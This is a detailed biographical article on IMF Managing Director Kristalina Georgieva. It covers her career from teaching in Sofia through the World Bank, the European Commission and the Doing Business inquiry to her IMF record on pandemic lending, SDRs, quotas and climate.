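# Kristalina Georgieva: career and the arrival of AI on the IMF's agenda

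## From teaching economics in Sofia to the European Commission, 1977–2016

Kristalina Georgieva is a Bulgarian economist who has been Managing Director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) since 1 October 2019 and began a second five-year term on 1 October 2024. The Managing Director heads the staff, about 3,100 people according to the IMF (2024), and chairs the Executive Board, where representatives of the member countries decide on lending and policy. She was the first person from an emerging-market economy to hold the post, Reuters reported in *WB's Georgieva first IMF chief from emerging economy* (2019).

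Georgieva has spent nearly all of her career since 1993 at three institutions. The World Bank is a government-owned lender that finances development projects and policy reform in poorer countries. The IMF is a fund of 191 member countries that monitors economies and lends to governments short of foreign currency. The European Commission is the executive of the European Union (EU). It proposes EU laws, manages the EU budget and carries out common policies. Each member country supplies one commissioner.

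### Teaching economics as central planning ended

Georgieva was born in Sofia in 1953 and studied political economy and sociology at the city's Karl Marx Higher Institute of Economics, now the University of National and World Economy (UNWE). She graduated in 1976 and taught at the institute from 1977 to 1991, though official biographies differ on her rank and when she left. The IMF's current online biography, *Kristalina Georgieva*, lists her as an associate professor from 1977 to 1993, while its longer curriculum vitae, *Kristalina Georgieva* (2019), gives 1991 as the end of her teaching. According to UNWE (2019), she became a lecturer in 1977, received her doctorate in 1986 and was promoted to associate professor only in 1991.

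Georgieva's doctoral thesis covered environmental policy and economic growth in the United States in the 1970s and early 1980s. Congress had passed the main federal laws on air and water pollution in that period, and American economists were arguing over how much such rules slowed growth. Writing in Sofia, she was studying from within a planned economy how private firms respond when a government makes pollution expensive. She continued to specialise in environmental economics for the next two decades.

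Georgieva was a research fellow at the London School of Economics in 1987–88, before the fall of the Berlin Wall, when few Bulgarian economists had worked in the West. She also taught as a visitor at the University of the South Pacific in Fiji. In 1991–92 she went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a Fulbright fellowship, a US government grant for academic exchange, and helped teach a graduate course called "Economies in Transition".

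Georgieva's microeconomics textbook came out in 1990, as Bulgaria was moving from central planning to a market economy. The country's long-time Communist leader, Todor Zhivkov, had lost power in November 1989, and the government freed most prices in February 1991. Under central planning, ministries decided what factories made and what goods cost, and economics students learned the theory behind that system. Microeconomics instead studies the choices households and firms make for themselves and how prices move as a result. According to the IMF, Georgieva's textbook on the subject was the first in Bulgarian, and she also co-wrote the first Bulgarian macroeconomics textbook.

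### The World Bank, 1993–2010

The World Bank hired Georgieva in 1993 as an environmental economist for Europe and Central Asia. Her best-documented work from those years concerns leaded petrol. Refiners added lead as a cheap way to raise the octane rating, which measures how well a fuel resists igniting too early in the engine. Cars then released the lead in their exhaust. Lead harms young children's neurological development and causes cardiovascular problems in adults.

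In 1993 ministers from 50 countries, meeting in Lucerne, endorsed an action programme for the environment in Central and Eastern Europe, and lead was among its priorities. The World Bank's contribution included *Phasing Out Lead From Gasoline in Central and Eastern Europe*, a study by the Bank economist Magda Lovei (1997). It estimated that vehicles produced 84 percent of the lead in Hungary's air, 61 percent in Bulgaria's and 40 percent in Poland's. After Hungary cut the use of lead in petrol, average concentrations in the air of central Budapest fell from between 2.5 and 5.4 micrograms per cubic metre in the 1980s to about 0.5 or 0.6 by 1994. Lead levels in children's blood also fell. The average among children sampled in the city centre was above 20 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1980s, but few children exceeded 10 in later tests. Lovei estimated that the earlier exposure may have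 lowered the IQ of children in the busiest districts by four points, compared with those in quieter suburbs.

Lovei found that the main obstacles to switching the whole region to unleaded petrol, despite the large gain, lay in policy and differed from place to place. Central European and Baltic governments wanted to join the EU and were already adopting its fuel standards, but many drivers and officials wrongly believed that their older cars could not run on unleaded petrol. Further east, official specifications still allowed a great deal of lead, refineries were in financial trouble and few politicians took an interest. Lovei proposed public information, taxes that favour unleaded fuel, and World Bank guarantees where commercial lenders would not pay for refinery upgrades. In *World Bank urges lead phaseout*, the trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal reported the Bank's estimate that the switch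 would cost about two US cents a litre, falling over time, and its view that a committed country could convert within five years.

Georgieva was the task manager, or staff member in charge, of the wider project to which the study belonged. Lovei prepared the report, with case studies by teams in Hungary, Poland, Bulgaria and Slovakia. Later accounts give Georgieva a larger role. When Bulgaria put her forward for a United Nations post in 2016, its ambassador, Panayotov (2016), in *Letter dated 28 September 2016 from the Permanent Representative of Bulgaria*, circulated a CV saying she "led the phasing-out of leaded gasoline in Central and Eastern Europe". This overstates her role, since Slovakia had eliminated leaded petrol by the end of 1996, before the study appeared, and Budapest's air had improved by 1994, a year after she joined the Bank. Governments set the new fuel rules and refiners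 made the new fuel, while Georgieva ran a project that assembled the evidence and advised governments that had yet to act.

In 1998 Georgieva moved to the Bank's East Asia and Pacific region, where she managed environmental work and later, as a director, took on social development too. From 2000 she was the Bank's director for environment worldwide. The IMF associates that period with the early development of carbon markets and with payment for ecological services, under which those who benefit from a forest or watershed pay the people who look after it. The IMF does not separate her contribution from the department's.

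In 2004 the Bank sent her to Moscow as country director for Russia, with a $2 billion project portfolio. Russia was earning heavily from oil and had less need of ordinary World Bank loans, so the office tried other products. One was lending without the usual sovereign guarantee, a national government's promise to repay if the borrower cannot. Without it, the Bank has to judge whether the borrower itself is sound. Another was advice for a fee, with no loan attached.

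Georgieva's next post, from 2007, was in Washington, as the World Bank's director for sustainable development. According to the IMF, she oversaw nearly two-thirds of the Bank's lending. The share was large because her department covered infrastructure, cities and agriculture as well as the environment, and roads and power stations are expensive. The Bank's board, rather than Georgieva, approved the loans.

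In 2008 Georgieva became vice president and corporate secretary of the World Bank, the go-between for its management, its board and the governments that own it. The financial crisis that year made the job more important, because poorer countries needed more loans, the Bank needed more capital to make them, and shareholders had to agree both on the money and on changes to how they governed the Bank. The IMF describes her role in those reforms as "key", though the shareholders made the decisions and her influence is hard to measure from outside. The post gave her two years of practice in getting governments to agree, which is much of what her later jobs required.

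### How a failed hearing opened a seat in Brussels

Georgieva was not Bulgaria's first choice for the European Commission. In late 2009 the government of Prime Minister Boyko Borissov nominated its foreign minister, Rumiana Jeleva, who was to be commissioner for international cooperation, humanitarian aid and crisis response. Nominees must first answer questions from a European Parliament committee. Agence Europe (2010), a Brussels news service, reported that after Jeleva's hearing on 12 January 2010, a majority of members challenged her appointment over her professional competence and her declarations of financial interests. The critics included the Socialists, Liberals, Greens, the far left and some Conservatives.

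Parliament could not reject Jeleva alone. It votes on the Commission as a whole, but it can threaten to block the entire team over one nominee, as the German broadcaster DW explained in *EU Commission approval* (2010). Blocking the team would have left the EU without a new executive, so the Bulgarian government came under pressure. Jeleva withdrew on 19 January, and Borissov immediately proposed Georgieva. She had advised him closely on financial matters since his government took office in July 2009, according to EUbusiness, a news site on EU affairs.

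The replacement hearing took place on 3 February, though some accounts give the following day, and lasted three hours. Members asked about coordination between aid workers and the military, about rising needs and shrinking budgets, and about whether a commissioner from Bulgaria would act independently. Georgieva promised to defend the EU's interests, and the committee applauded. But *Bulgaria's Georgieva Gives Solid Performance* (2010), in the Brussels weekly European Voice, called the performance "solid if unspectacular" and noted that relieved members clapped even unremarkable statements. *Bulgarian Commissioner Designate Sails Through MEP Hearing*, in EUobserver, called the session "tame".

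Parliament tested Georgieva less severely than her warm reception suggests, because the committee had already asserted itself by removing Jeleva, the first nominee, and the rest of the Commission could not take office until it cleared a replacement. Georgieva did know the subject, which Jeleva had not shown. On 9 February Parliament approved the whole Commission by 488 votes to 137, with 72 abstentions, and Georgieva started work the next day.

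### Humanitarian aid and disaster response, 2010–2014

The earthquake that destroyed much of Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital, struck on the day of Jeleva's hearing. Three weeks later Georgieva told the committee that Haiti would be her priority. Publish What You Fund, which campaigns for openness about aid money, summarised the plan in *Georgieva* (2010). The first priorities were shelter, health services and getting the Haitian government working again, so that reconstruction could begin. The group welcomed her call for more transparency in the funds that pass through the Commission.

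EU governments had made their first pledges to Haiti in January, before Georgieva took office. Her task was to coordinate the response, and the EU became the country's main humanitarian donor. The Commission usually pays UN agencies, the Red Cross and charities to deliver such aid, so a commissioner's influence is over where the money goes, how fast, and on what conditions.

Disaster response within Europe works differently, because the rescue teams, pumps and aircraft belong to national governments. The new portfolio combined this work, known as civil protection, with humanitarian aid for the first time. Georgieva's main addition was the Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which opened in Brussels in 2013. Its staff watch for disasters around the clock. When a country asks for help, they pass the request to other governments, collect offers and arrange for the right equipment to arrive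 without duplication. In May 2014, when floods hit Serbia and its neighbours, Georgieva coordinated assistance and helped Serbia prepare a request for as much as €1 billion a year in aid.

According to the IMF's 2019 CV, Georgieva led "the creation of the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism", through which governments share disaster-response resources. But the mechanism dates from 2001, when she was still at the World Bank. The IMF's current biography is closer to the truth in saying that she made civil protection significantly more efficient.

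The usual figure for the scale of the humanitarian work, more than 500 million people aided over the whole term, or about 100 million a year, comes from the CV that Panayotov circulated. The CV gives no method for the count, and people caught in long wars may have been counted more than once. The figure is best read as a measure of how many people EU-funded programmes reached under Georgieva, not how many would have gone without help under another commissioner. Contemporaries in Brussels were impressed, and European Voice named her both "European of the Year" and "Commissioner of the Year" in 2010.

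### The budget and the staff, 2014–2016

In August 2014 Bulgaria nominated Georgieva for a second term on the Commission, hoping she would become EU foreign policy chief. Jean-Claude Juncker, its incoming president, instead made her vice-president for budget and human resources from 1 November. She was the only one of Juncker's seven vice-presidents who had never been a national minister.

The IMF now says the post came with responsibility for a budget of €161 billion and 33,000 staff. Its 2019 CV for Georgieva and Bulgaria's 2016 letter both give €155 billion. The figures probably differ because the EU sets a new budget every year. The Commission proposes each budget, and national governments and Parliament then negotiate and adopt it, so Georgieva did not decide alone how to spend the money. Much of the spending also passes through national authorities, mainly as farm subsidies and support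 for poorer regions. The vice-president drafts the proposal, defends it in the negotiations, and afterwards answers to Parliament, the governments and the EU's Court of Auditors for how the money was used.

The refugee crisis of 2015 strained that arrangement. More than a million people reached Europe that year, after the EU had drawn up its spending plans, and Georgieva had to find money within a budget that governments were reluctant to enlarge. Accounts differ on how much she found. According to the CV that Panayotov sent to the UN in 2016, funding for the crisis had "more than doubled"; three years later the IMF wrote that she had "tripled" it. Neither document gives a starting amount or the years being compared. The increase was real and large, but it also needed the votes of Parliament and the national governments.

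Georgieva pressed for more women in senior and middle management. Panayotov says the number of women in senior positions rose significantly under her leadership, but again gives no figures.

In May 2015 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed Georgieva and Sultan Nazrin Shah, of the Malaysian state of Perak, to co-chair a panel on how to close the gap between humanitarian needs and the money available. By the next year people were talking about her as a possible successor to Ban.

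### The bid for UN Secretary-General, 2016

The UN General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council. To be recommended, a candidate needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before the formal vote, the Council holds secret straw polls in which each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In later rounds, the permanent members use ballots of a different colour, which reveals a likely veto but not which country cast it.

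Many governments wanted a woman as UN Secretary-General, and many thought it was Eastern Europe's turn. Bulgaria's candidate, Irina Bokova, met both criteria. She headed UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and the Borissov government had nominated her in February 2016. Her results were disappointing. The tallies below, from Security Council Report's *Secretary-General Appointment* (2016), compare them with those of António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, in the order encourage, discourage, no opinion.

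| Straw poll, 2016 | Guterres | Bokova |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 12–0–3 | 9–4–2 |
| 5 August | 11–2–2 | 7–7–1 |
| 29 August | 11–3–1 | 7–5–3 |
| 9 September | 12–2–1 | 7–5–3 |
| 26 September | 12–2–1 | 6–7–2 |

Borissov had warned that he would drop Bokova unless she came first or second in the September 26 poll, DW reported in *Bulgaria switches candidate for UN chief* (2016). She came sixth, and two days later his cabinet nominated Georgieva as Bulgaria's "sole and unique candidate". Bokova refused to withdraw and stayed in the race without her country's support.

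Georgieva took unpaid leave from the Commission for October, and the German commissioner Günther Oettinger stood in for her. Leviev-Sawyer (2016) reported in *Bulgaria's Georgieva takes unpaid leave from European Commission for UN race* that a Commission spokesperson promised a "strict separation" between her UN campaign and her official work. She was in New York at an awkward time. EUobserver noted in *Budget commissioner Georgieva leaves for UN campaign* that talks on the 2017 budget and on a revision of the EU's spending plan for 2014–2020, which she was in charge of, were entering their last stage.

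Georgieva's campaign for UN Secretary-General lasted a week. On 3 October she presented a programme to the General Assembly and took questions, as the other candidates had done months earlier. On 5 October the Security Council held its first poll with coloured ballots. Guterres received 13 encouragements, two members had no opinion and none discouraged him. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Resolution Recommending António Guterres as the Next Secretary-General* (2016), every other candidate had fewer than nine encouragements and at least one potential veto. Georgieva finished below Bokova, who still had seven encouragements. The Council recommended Guterres the next day.

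Borissov's opponents in Sofia demanded that he resign, but he refused. Some commentators blamed the late switch for the defeat. An opinion article in the Diplomatic Courier, a magazine on international affairs, accused his government of undermining Bokova throughout her campaign and then splitting the Bulgarian effort a week before a crucial poll. The tactics were clumsy, and some Council members had already said they wanted no new names. But judging from the table, an earlier start seems unlikely to have been enough. Guterres had led every round since July and had 12 encouragements before Georgieva entered. To beat him, she needed a permanent member to veto him, and none did. Because the ballots are secret, it is not publicly certain which permanent members opposed her, or whether they objected to her in particular or had simply settled on Guterres.

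Georgieva returned to the Commission, but before the end of October she told Juncker that she was leaving to become chief executive of the World Bank in January 2017. Juncker accepted her decision "with great regret", according to the Commission's *Statement on the Decision of Vice-President Kristalina Georgieva*.

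## Chief executive of the World Bank and the Doing Business inquiry

Georgieva returned to the World Bank on 2 January 2017 in the new post of chief executive. She ranked below the president, Jim Yong Kim, who also chaired the board. She oversaw the two arms that lend to governments: the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), mainly for middle-income countries, and the International Development Association, for the poorest. She also oversaw the research department, Development Economics. The Bank abolished the post after she left for the IMF in 2019.

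Kim stepped down early in 2019, and Georgieva served as interim president from 1 February to 8 April, when David Malpass took over. Her biography on the World Bank's blog site gives the length of her term as three months, but the dates span just over two.

### The 2018 capital increase

The biggest task of those years was persuading the Bank's member governments to put in more money. Governments pay for part of their shares in cash (paid-in capital) and promise the rest (callable capital), which the Bank can demand only if it cannot repay its debts. The Bank raises most of what it lends by selling bonds, and more capital lets it borrow and lend more without worrying bondholders.

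On 21 April 2018 ministers endorsed $13 billion in new paid-in capital for the World Bank Group (World Bank, 2018). IBRD was to get $7.5 billion of this, and the International Finance Corporation, which invests in private companies, $5.5 billion. IBRD also got $52.6 billion in callable capital. The group expected its annual lending to rise from about $59 billion to an average of about $100 billion through 2030, according to Reuters' *World Bank shareholders back $13b capital increase* (2018).

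The United States, the largest shareholder, had refused the request in October 2017. The Trump administration argued that countries able to finance their own development, such as China, should stop relying on the Bank. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin accepted the increase in April because it came with reforms to the lending rules, as Hürriyet Daily News' *World Bank shareholders approve $13 bln capital increase* reported. Better-off middle-income countries, including China, would pay more to borrow. The Bank also promised to operate more efficiently. Shareholders agreed to shift some voting power towards under-represented countries, and China's shareholding rose.

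Biographies often credit Georgieva with securing the capital increase, but The Vibes' *IMF chief denies altering World Bank report to appease China* describes it as one of Kim's signature achievements, and the Bank's announcement quoted only Kim. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two ran the campaign together. Georgieva told the investigators that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the campaign had missed its goals. She clearly worked hard for the increase, but it needed Washington's support, and Washington changed its mind because of the lending reforms.

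### How Doing Business ranked countries

Machen and the other lawyers worked for WilmerHale, a US law firm. The Bank had hired WilmerHale in January 2021 to find out who had tampered with Doing Business, the Bank's yearly ranking of 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a business. Governments advertised a good rank, and investors consulted the ranking.

Local lawyers, accountants and other specialists answered questions about a standard imaginary company, such as how many days it would need to register. Staff turned each answer into a score from 0, for the worst performance, to 100, for the best seen anywhere:

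score = 100 × (worst − actual) ÷ (worst − best)

If the worst figure were 100 days and the best were zero, a country that took 25 days would score 75. Staff averaged the scores within each of ten areas, including starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and then averaged the ten area scores. They used data from one city for most economies, but a weighted average of data from Beijing and Shanghai for China.

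The Bank ranked countries by these totals, so a country could improve its rules and still fall if countries ranked near it improved more. This happened to China in the 2018 edition, which the Bank prepared during 2017.

### China's rank in the 2018 edition

China had ranked 78th in the previous edition, and from May 2017 its officials complained to Kim and others that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. Kim replied that the method might need updating but encouraged them to keep reforming, which he said was his answer to every government that complained. On 11 October the research department sent Kim's office the final rankings, with China in 85th place. Five days later a Doing Business manager approved the report for printing.

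Machen and colleagues found that Kim's aides then asked the team, on 17 October, to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included. Hong Kong ranked fifth on its own, and adding it would have raised China to 70th.

| Version | China's rank |
|---|---|
| Previous year's edition | 78 |
| Final draft, October 2017 | 85 |
| Simulation with Hong Kong's data added | 70 |
| Published 2018 edition | 78 |

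According to the lawyers, Georgieva took charge of the problem on 18 October. She told the team that they could not add Hong Kong, for political reasons, and needed a different solution. A manager suggested counting only the better-scoring of China's two cities, and she asked for a simulation. At the same meeting she rebuked the Bank's country director for China for mishandling the relationship with Beijing.

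The two-city idea failed because it would have helped China's competitors too. On 19 October the head of Development Economics advised Georgieva to publish the real numbers and explain China's progress in the text. Later that day, a Doing Business manager learned that Georgieva had asked her adviser Simeon Djankov, a former Bulgarian finance minister and one of the ranking's founders, to see the report through to publication.

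With Djankov involved, a few managers looked for Chinese data points that they could plausibly question and change without disturbing other countries' results. They chose three, which affected China's scores for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. On credit, they gave China more points for a secured-loan law that the team had earlier marked down. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so the change looked defensible.

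The changes added almost ten points across the three areas. Each area counted for a tenth of China's total, so the total rose by nearly one point. This moved China up seven places to 78th, the same rank as the year before. Djankov replied "Excellent work" and told the team to publish.

Georgieva thanked the head of Development Economics for doing his "bit for multilateralism". On the last weekend of October she drove to a Doing Business manager's home to collect a printed copy and thanked the manager for helping to "resolve the problem". She told the lawyers that she had never visited the manager at home before and could not recall why she had not had the copy brought to the office.

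The lawyers concluded that Georgieva and Djankov had pressured the team to change China's data. Kim's aides had separately pressed for a change of method, presumably at his direction, but the lawyers found no proof that he had ordered improper changes. They had reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees, though the Bank had wiped the phones of staff who had left or changed devices.

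The evidence for a link to the capital talks is weaker. It consists of the timing, Georgieva's intense interest in the campaign, and the remark about multilateralism, which the head of Development Economics took to mean not angering China during the negotiations. The lawyers cited no message in which anyone offered China a better rank in exchange for its support. China also wanted a larger shareholding, so it had its own reason to back the increase, which makes an explicit trade less likely. The evidence much better supports the lawyers' more modest claim that the Bank's leaders did not want to upset an important shareholder at a delicate moment.

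### Saudi Arabia and the 2020 edition

WilmerHale's lawyers traced the changes in the 2020 edition to Djankov, who was running Development Economics by 2019. Their report does not support the claim, made in many later summaries, that Georgieva also ordered changes for Saudi Arabia.

In the August 2019 draft of that edition's list of most-improved countries, Jordan came first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan off the top. When a check showed that Jordan's data were correct, the team instead raised Saudi Arabia's score by adding a point for its treatment of debts and cutting the estimated time firms spent on value-added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed its data too, which did not affect its rank. Djankov said the request to move Jordan came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied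 suggesting it. He also had the team leave out three reforms by Azerbaijan, whose government he distrusted.

Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that the ranking measured. A higher place would have made that advice look effective, which gave the Bank a conflict of interest. Machen and colleagues found no evidence that the president's office or any board member took part in the 2020 changes. In this part of their account, they mention Georgieva only as having received a March 2019 briefing that included Saudi complaints. The team altered the Saudi data on 30 September, the day before she started at the IMF, and she had been on leave from the Bank since early August.

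Georgieva bears some responsibility for Djankov's position. Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the Bank who left after criticising the rankings, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that she asked Djankov to take over the department. Employees told WilmerHale that Djankov bullied them and punished dissent. They took their concerns about the data to the department's management only after he left the Bank in April 2020.

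The Bank paused the next edition that August. On 16 September 2021 it released the WilmerHale report and announced that it was ending Doing Business (World Bank, 2021). Reuters reported that, a few weeks earlier, outside economists had recommended an overhaul, partly to stop governments manipulating their scores. By December the Bank was planning a replacement. The Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business Report greatly exaggerated* (2021) criticised the Bank for still not dealing with the ranking's bias towards private business.

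### Georgieva's defence

Georgieva rejected the findings at once. She gave a fuller answer in a letter of 21 September to the head of the IMF Board's ethics committee, described in Bloomberg's *Georgieva Gives IMF Board Detailed Defense on World Bank Probe* (2021). She wrote that she had asked the team to check every data point and to address complaints from many countries that their reforms had not raised their rank. She said she learned only later that the team had changed China's data. She also pointed out that China's rank had stayed the same. This argument is weak because China would have dropped to 85th without the changes.

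In a statement for the IMF Board, Georgieva said that she had protected the data by blocking the Hong Kong proposal (obtained by Shalal, 2021, *IMF's Georgieva accuses former World Bank President Kim's office of manipulation*). The lawyers agreed that she blocked it, but by their account she gave a political reason and then asked for a test of another method that might raise China's ranking. The episode is therefore weak evidence that she was concerned about accuracy.

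Her most useful defender was Shanta Devarajan, who knew the events at first hand as head of Development Economics in 2017. He wrote that the changes either corrected coding errors or involved matters of judgement, and that he never felt under pressure, according to International Business Times' *IMF chief says she did not pressure anyone*. But he had acknowledged to the lawyers that the team's leaders made judgement calls that pushed the data in a certain direction for geopolitical reasons. Even if each change was defensible alone, the managers had searched only for changes that would help China. Lower-ranking employees told the lawyers that they could not challenge an order from the top without risking their jobs.

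Georgieva also denied asking Djankov to get involved, and Djankov denied having any role. Devarajan and the Doing Business managers contradicted them. Emails and building-access records support the managers' claim that Djankov took part in the work, but they do not prove who brought him in. Romer argues that Djankov, as an outside adviser to Georgieva, could approve publication only on her behalf. That inference is reasonable and makes Georgieva's account harder to accept.

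Georgieva also objected to the procedure. In a statement reported in Reuters' *IMF chief Georgieva says she was misled by law firm* (2021), she said WilmerHale had told her that she was not a subject of the investigation and that her testimony was confidential. The firm answered that it had followed the Bank's rules and had told her that the Bank could disclose what she said.

### The IMF Board's decision and what followed

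The accusations concerned Georgieva's work at the World Bank, but they threatened her position at the IMF because governments rely on the IMF's data and on its willingness to give large members unwelcome news. The Executive Board met eight times on the matter and questioned both WilmerHale's lawyers and Georgieva twice. On 11 October 2021 it concluded that the information presented "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role. It also expressed full confidence in her leadership, according to MercoPress' *IMF Board reaffirms full confidence in Managing Director Georgieva Kristalina* (2021).

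The decision let Georgieva stay but did not clear her. The Board said only that nobody had proved she had acted improperly, and it did not reject WilmerHale's account of events. In its statement, the Board did not mention any interviews with the Doing Business staff, whose testimony was central to the case. The directors were also judging the person who chairs their meetings.

U.S. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told Georgieva that the report raised legitimate concerns, but that there was no basis for changing the IMF's leadership "absent further direct evidence" about Georgieva's role, according to the Treasury's *READOUT* (2021). Yellen also said the Treasury would evaluate any new findings.

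A second WilmerHale inquiry, into possible misconduct by current and former World Bank staff, was still under way and covered Georgieva. On 22 October her lawyer asked the Bank's board to hear her. The board refused, Rappler reported, saying it had no role in staff investigations. The report was due about two months later and was to go to the human resources department. If the inquiry found wrongdoing, the Bank could bar her from its buildings, but she would keep her pension.

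The IMF also examined its own safeguards, and in June 2022 the Board and management reported that the Fund's protections for data and analysis were generally robust. They also reported that staff still saw its culture as too hierarchical and that the Fund needed to address fears of retaliation. The IMF (2022) promised clearer rules on management's role in approving staff reports, and planned to let its ombudsperson and mediator handle complaints that management or the Board had unduly influenced staff. Georgieva had denied using that kind of pressure at the World Bank.

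## Managing Director of the IMF: selection, powers and record since 2019

Christine Lagarde's move to the European Central Bank opened the top job at the IMF in July 2019, while Georgieva was still chief executive of the World Bank. In principle, anyone in the world could compete for it. Any member of the Executive Board may nominate a candidate, as may any of the IMF's governors, who are mostly finance ministers and central bank heads. If many people stand, the Board draws up a shortlist of three, interviews them and chooses one. It can decide by a majority of the votes cast, but it tries to agree without a vote.

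The Managing Director has been a European since the IMF began work in 1946, and the head of the World Bank has been an American, though no rule requires either. The custom survives because European governments and the United States together hold nearly half the votes at the IMF, so a candidate whom both support needs few votes from other countries.

### The contest of 2019

The real competition was therefore among EU governments, which wanted to put forward a single name. Georgieva's main rival was Jeroen Dijsselbloem, a former Dutch finance minister. Several southern governments disliked him for defending spending cuts during the euro crisis. On 2 August 2019 Georgieva won the support of 56 percent of the EU's governments, representing 57 percent of its population. The EU's usual voting rule required 65 percent of the population, but Dijsselbloem conceded.

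Georgieva was also too old under IMF by-laws dating from 1951, which barred the Board from appointing anyone aged 65 or over. She turned 66 that August. The Board proposed scrapping the limit, arguing that neither its own members nor the World Bank's president faced one. The governors agreed on 5 September, the day before nominations closed. The argument was reasonable, but the timing made it obvious that the change would help Georgieva.

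Georgieva was the only candidate. The Board selected her on 25 September, and she started on 1 October. In a statement quoted in BTA's *Bulgarian Economist Kristalina Georgieva Selected as IMF Managing Director*, she said her immediate priority was to help countries reduce the risk of crises and prepare for downturns. She added that supporting sound policy also meant dealing with inequality, climate risks and rapid technological change.

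Governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America have long objected to Europe's hold on the post. The IMF responds that its procedure is open and based on merit, and Georgieva's supporters could add that she came from an emerging-market economy. But she got the job as the EU's candidate, after a contest in which no government outside the EU took part. Her appointment widened the range of Europeans who might lead the IMF, but it continued the custom of choosing a European.

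### What the Managing Director controls

The Managing Director hires, organises and dismisses the IMF's staff. In September 2026, for example, Georgieva announced that she intended to appoint Isabel Schnabel, of the European Central Bank, to head the department that covers financial markets (IMF, 2026). The Managing Director also proposes what the institution should work on. Twice a year Georgieva publishes a Global Policy Agenda, which sets out priorities for member governments and the IMF.

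The Board decides on loans and policy, and Georgieva, as its chair, can vote only to break a tie. Under the IMF's *Terms of Appointment of Kristalina Georgieva as Managing Director* (2024), the Board assesses her performance confidentially each year and can dismiss her at any time. She owes loyalty to the IMF alone, so she may not act for Bulgaria or the EU.

The Board has 25 members, but their votes carry different weights. Each country has a quota, which broadly reflects the size of its economy. The quota determines most of the country's voting power and how much money it commits to the IMF, and it affects how much the country can borrow. The United States has the largest share of the votes, about 16.5 percent, so it can block the most important decisions on its own, because they need 85 percent.

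### Surveillance and the meaning of "macro-critical"

The IMF lends to some of its members but monitors all of them. In this work, which it calls surveillance, it follows and advises on each country's economic and financial policies and oversees the international monetary system. The main instrument is the Article IV consultation, named after a clause in the IMF's founding treaty. The Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF's upcoming surveillance review* (2025) likens surveillance to an annual health check. Staff economists question the finance ministry, the central bank and others, then write a report for the Board to discuss. A government that does not need to borrow can ignore the advice.

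A 2012 Board decision set the scope of these reviews. Staff always cover exchange rates, interest rates and other monetary policy, public finances and the financial sector, but they cover other subjects only if they are macro-critical. The IMF's *2026 Comprehensive Surveillance Review* defines a macro-critical policy as one that significantly influences a country's domestic stability or balance of payments, now or in the future. The balance of payments records a country's transactions with the rest of the world, and problems with it can leave the country unable to pay for imports or repay foreign debts.

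The result of the test depends on the country. Building rules are normally outside the IMF's remit, but they might fall within it on a small island where one hurricane could destroy a year's income and force the government to borrow heavily abroad. This flexibility let the IMF take up new subjects without rewriting its treaty, but it also let critics argue that almost anything could qualify.

### Pandemic lending and the $650 billion allocation

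Covid-19 reached most of the IMF's members within six months of Georgieva's arrival. The Board raised the limits on emergency loans, which carry few of the usual policy conditions, and dozens of governments applied at once. The IMF also gave its poorest members relief on their debt payments to it. According to the IMF, the Board approved more than $360 billion in new financing for 97 countries between the start of the pandemic and April 2024. That total includes lending after the food and energy price shocks of 2022. Governments did not necessarily receive all of the money, because the IMF pays out most loans in instalments and some countries arrange credit lines only as insurance.

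In August 2021 the IMF also created Special Drawing Rights (SDRs) worth $650 billion, the largest allocation in its history. SDRs are a reserve asset that a government can hold or exchange with another member for dollars, euros or other major currencies. A government pays interest if its holdings fall below the amount it received.

The IMF has to share out such an allocation in proportion to quotas:

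country's allocation = total allocation × country's share of quotas

A country with 0.1 percent of all quotas therefore received $650 million. The United States, with about 17.4 percent, received some $113 billion that it did not need. Emerging and developing countries together got around $275 billion, well under half of the total, so most of the money went to the countries with the least use for it. Even a small allocation was valuable to a poor country with few reserves, because it came without conditions and did not have to be repaid on a schedule.

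Georgieva and the Board tried to correct this by asking richer members to lend their spare SDRs. Some went to the IMF's existing fund for low-income countries and others to a new one, the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which began operating in October 2022. The trust makes long-term loans to help countries prepare for slow-moving threats to their balance of payments, provided they also have a regular IMF programme.

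### A quota increase that needed Congress

SDRs increased members' reserves, but the IMF's own lending depends mainly on quotas. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50 percent quota increase for every member. This would leave each country's share unchanged, so China would gain no influence, although its economy had grown much faster than its quota. The increase was also meant to replace money that the IMF borrows from some members, so it would make the IMF's resources more permanent without adding much to the total.

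The Board later credited Georgieva with "having secured" the increase. Governments had agreed to it, but it could take effect only once members holding 85 percent of quotas ratified it, which is impossible without the United States. Too few had done so by October 2025, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's statement analysis Annual Meetings 2025* (2025). The US had still not ratified it the following April, when the Treasury said it was still committed to getting Congress's approval.

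### How climate came within the remit

IMF economists were writing about climate change long before Georgieva arrived. The first working paper appeared in 1990, and Lagarde issued a statement on the IMF's role in 2015. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Fund's Approach to Climate-Related Issues* describes the early work as slow-growing and often tangential, and dates the large expansion to 2021–22.

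Two decisions in 2021 were decisive for the IMF's work on climate change. Under that year's review of surveillance, staff were to look beyond the usual one to five years, a period too short for most climate damage to show up. The IMF's reviews of individual countries were to cover preparing for climate damage and moving to a low-carbon economy where these were macro-critical. Cutting emissions for the world's benefit belonged mainly in the IMF's global reports, though staff were strongly encouraged to raise it with the largest emitters. In July the Board then endorsed a climate strategy covering surveillance, technical advice and training. Directors remained divided over whether climate should affect lending.

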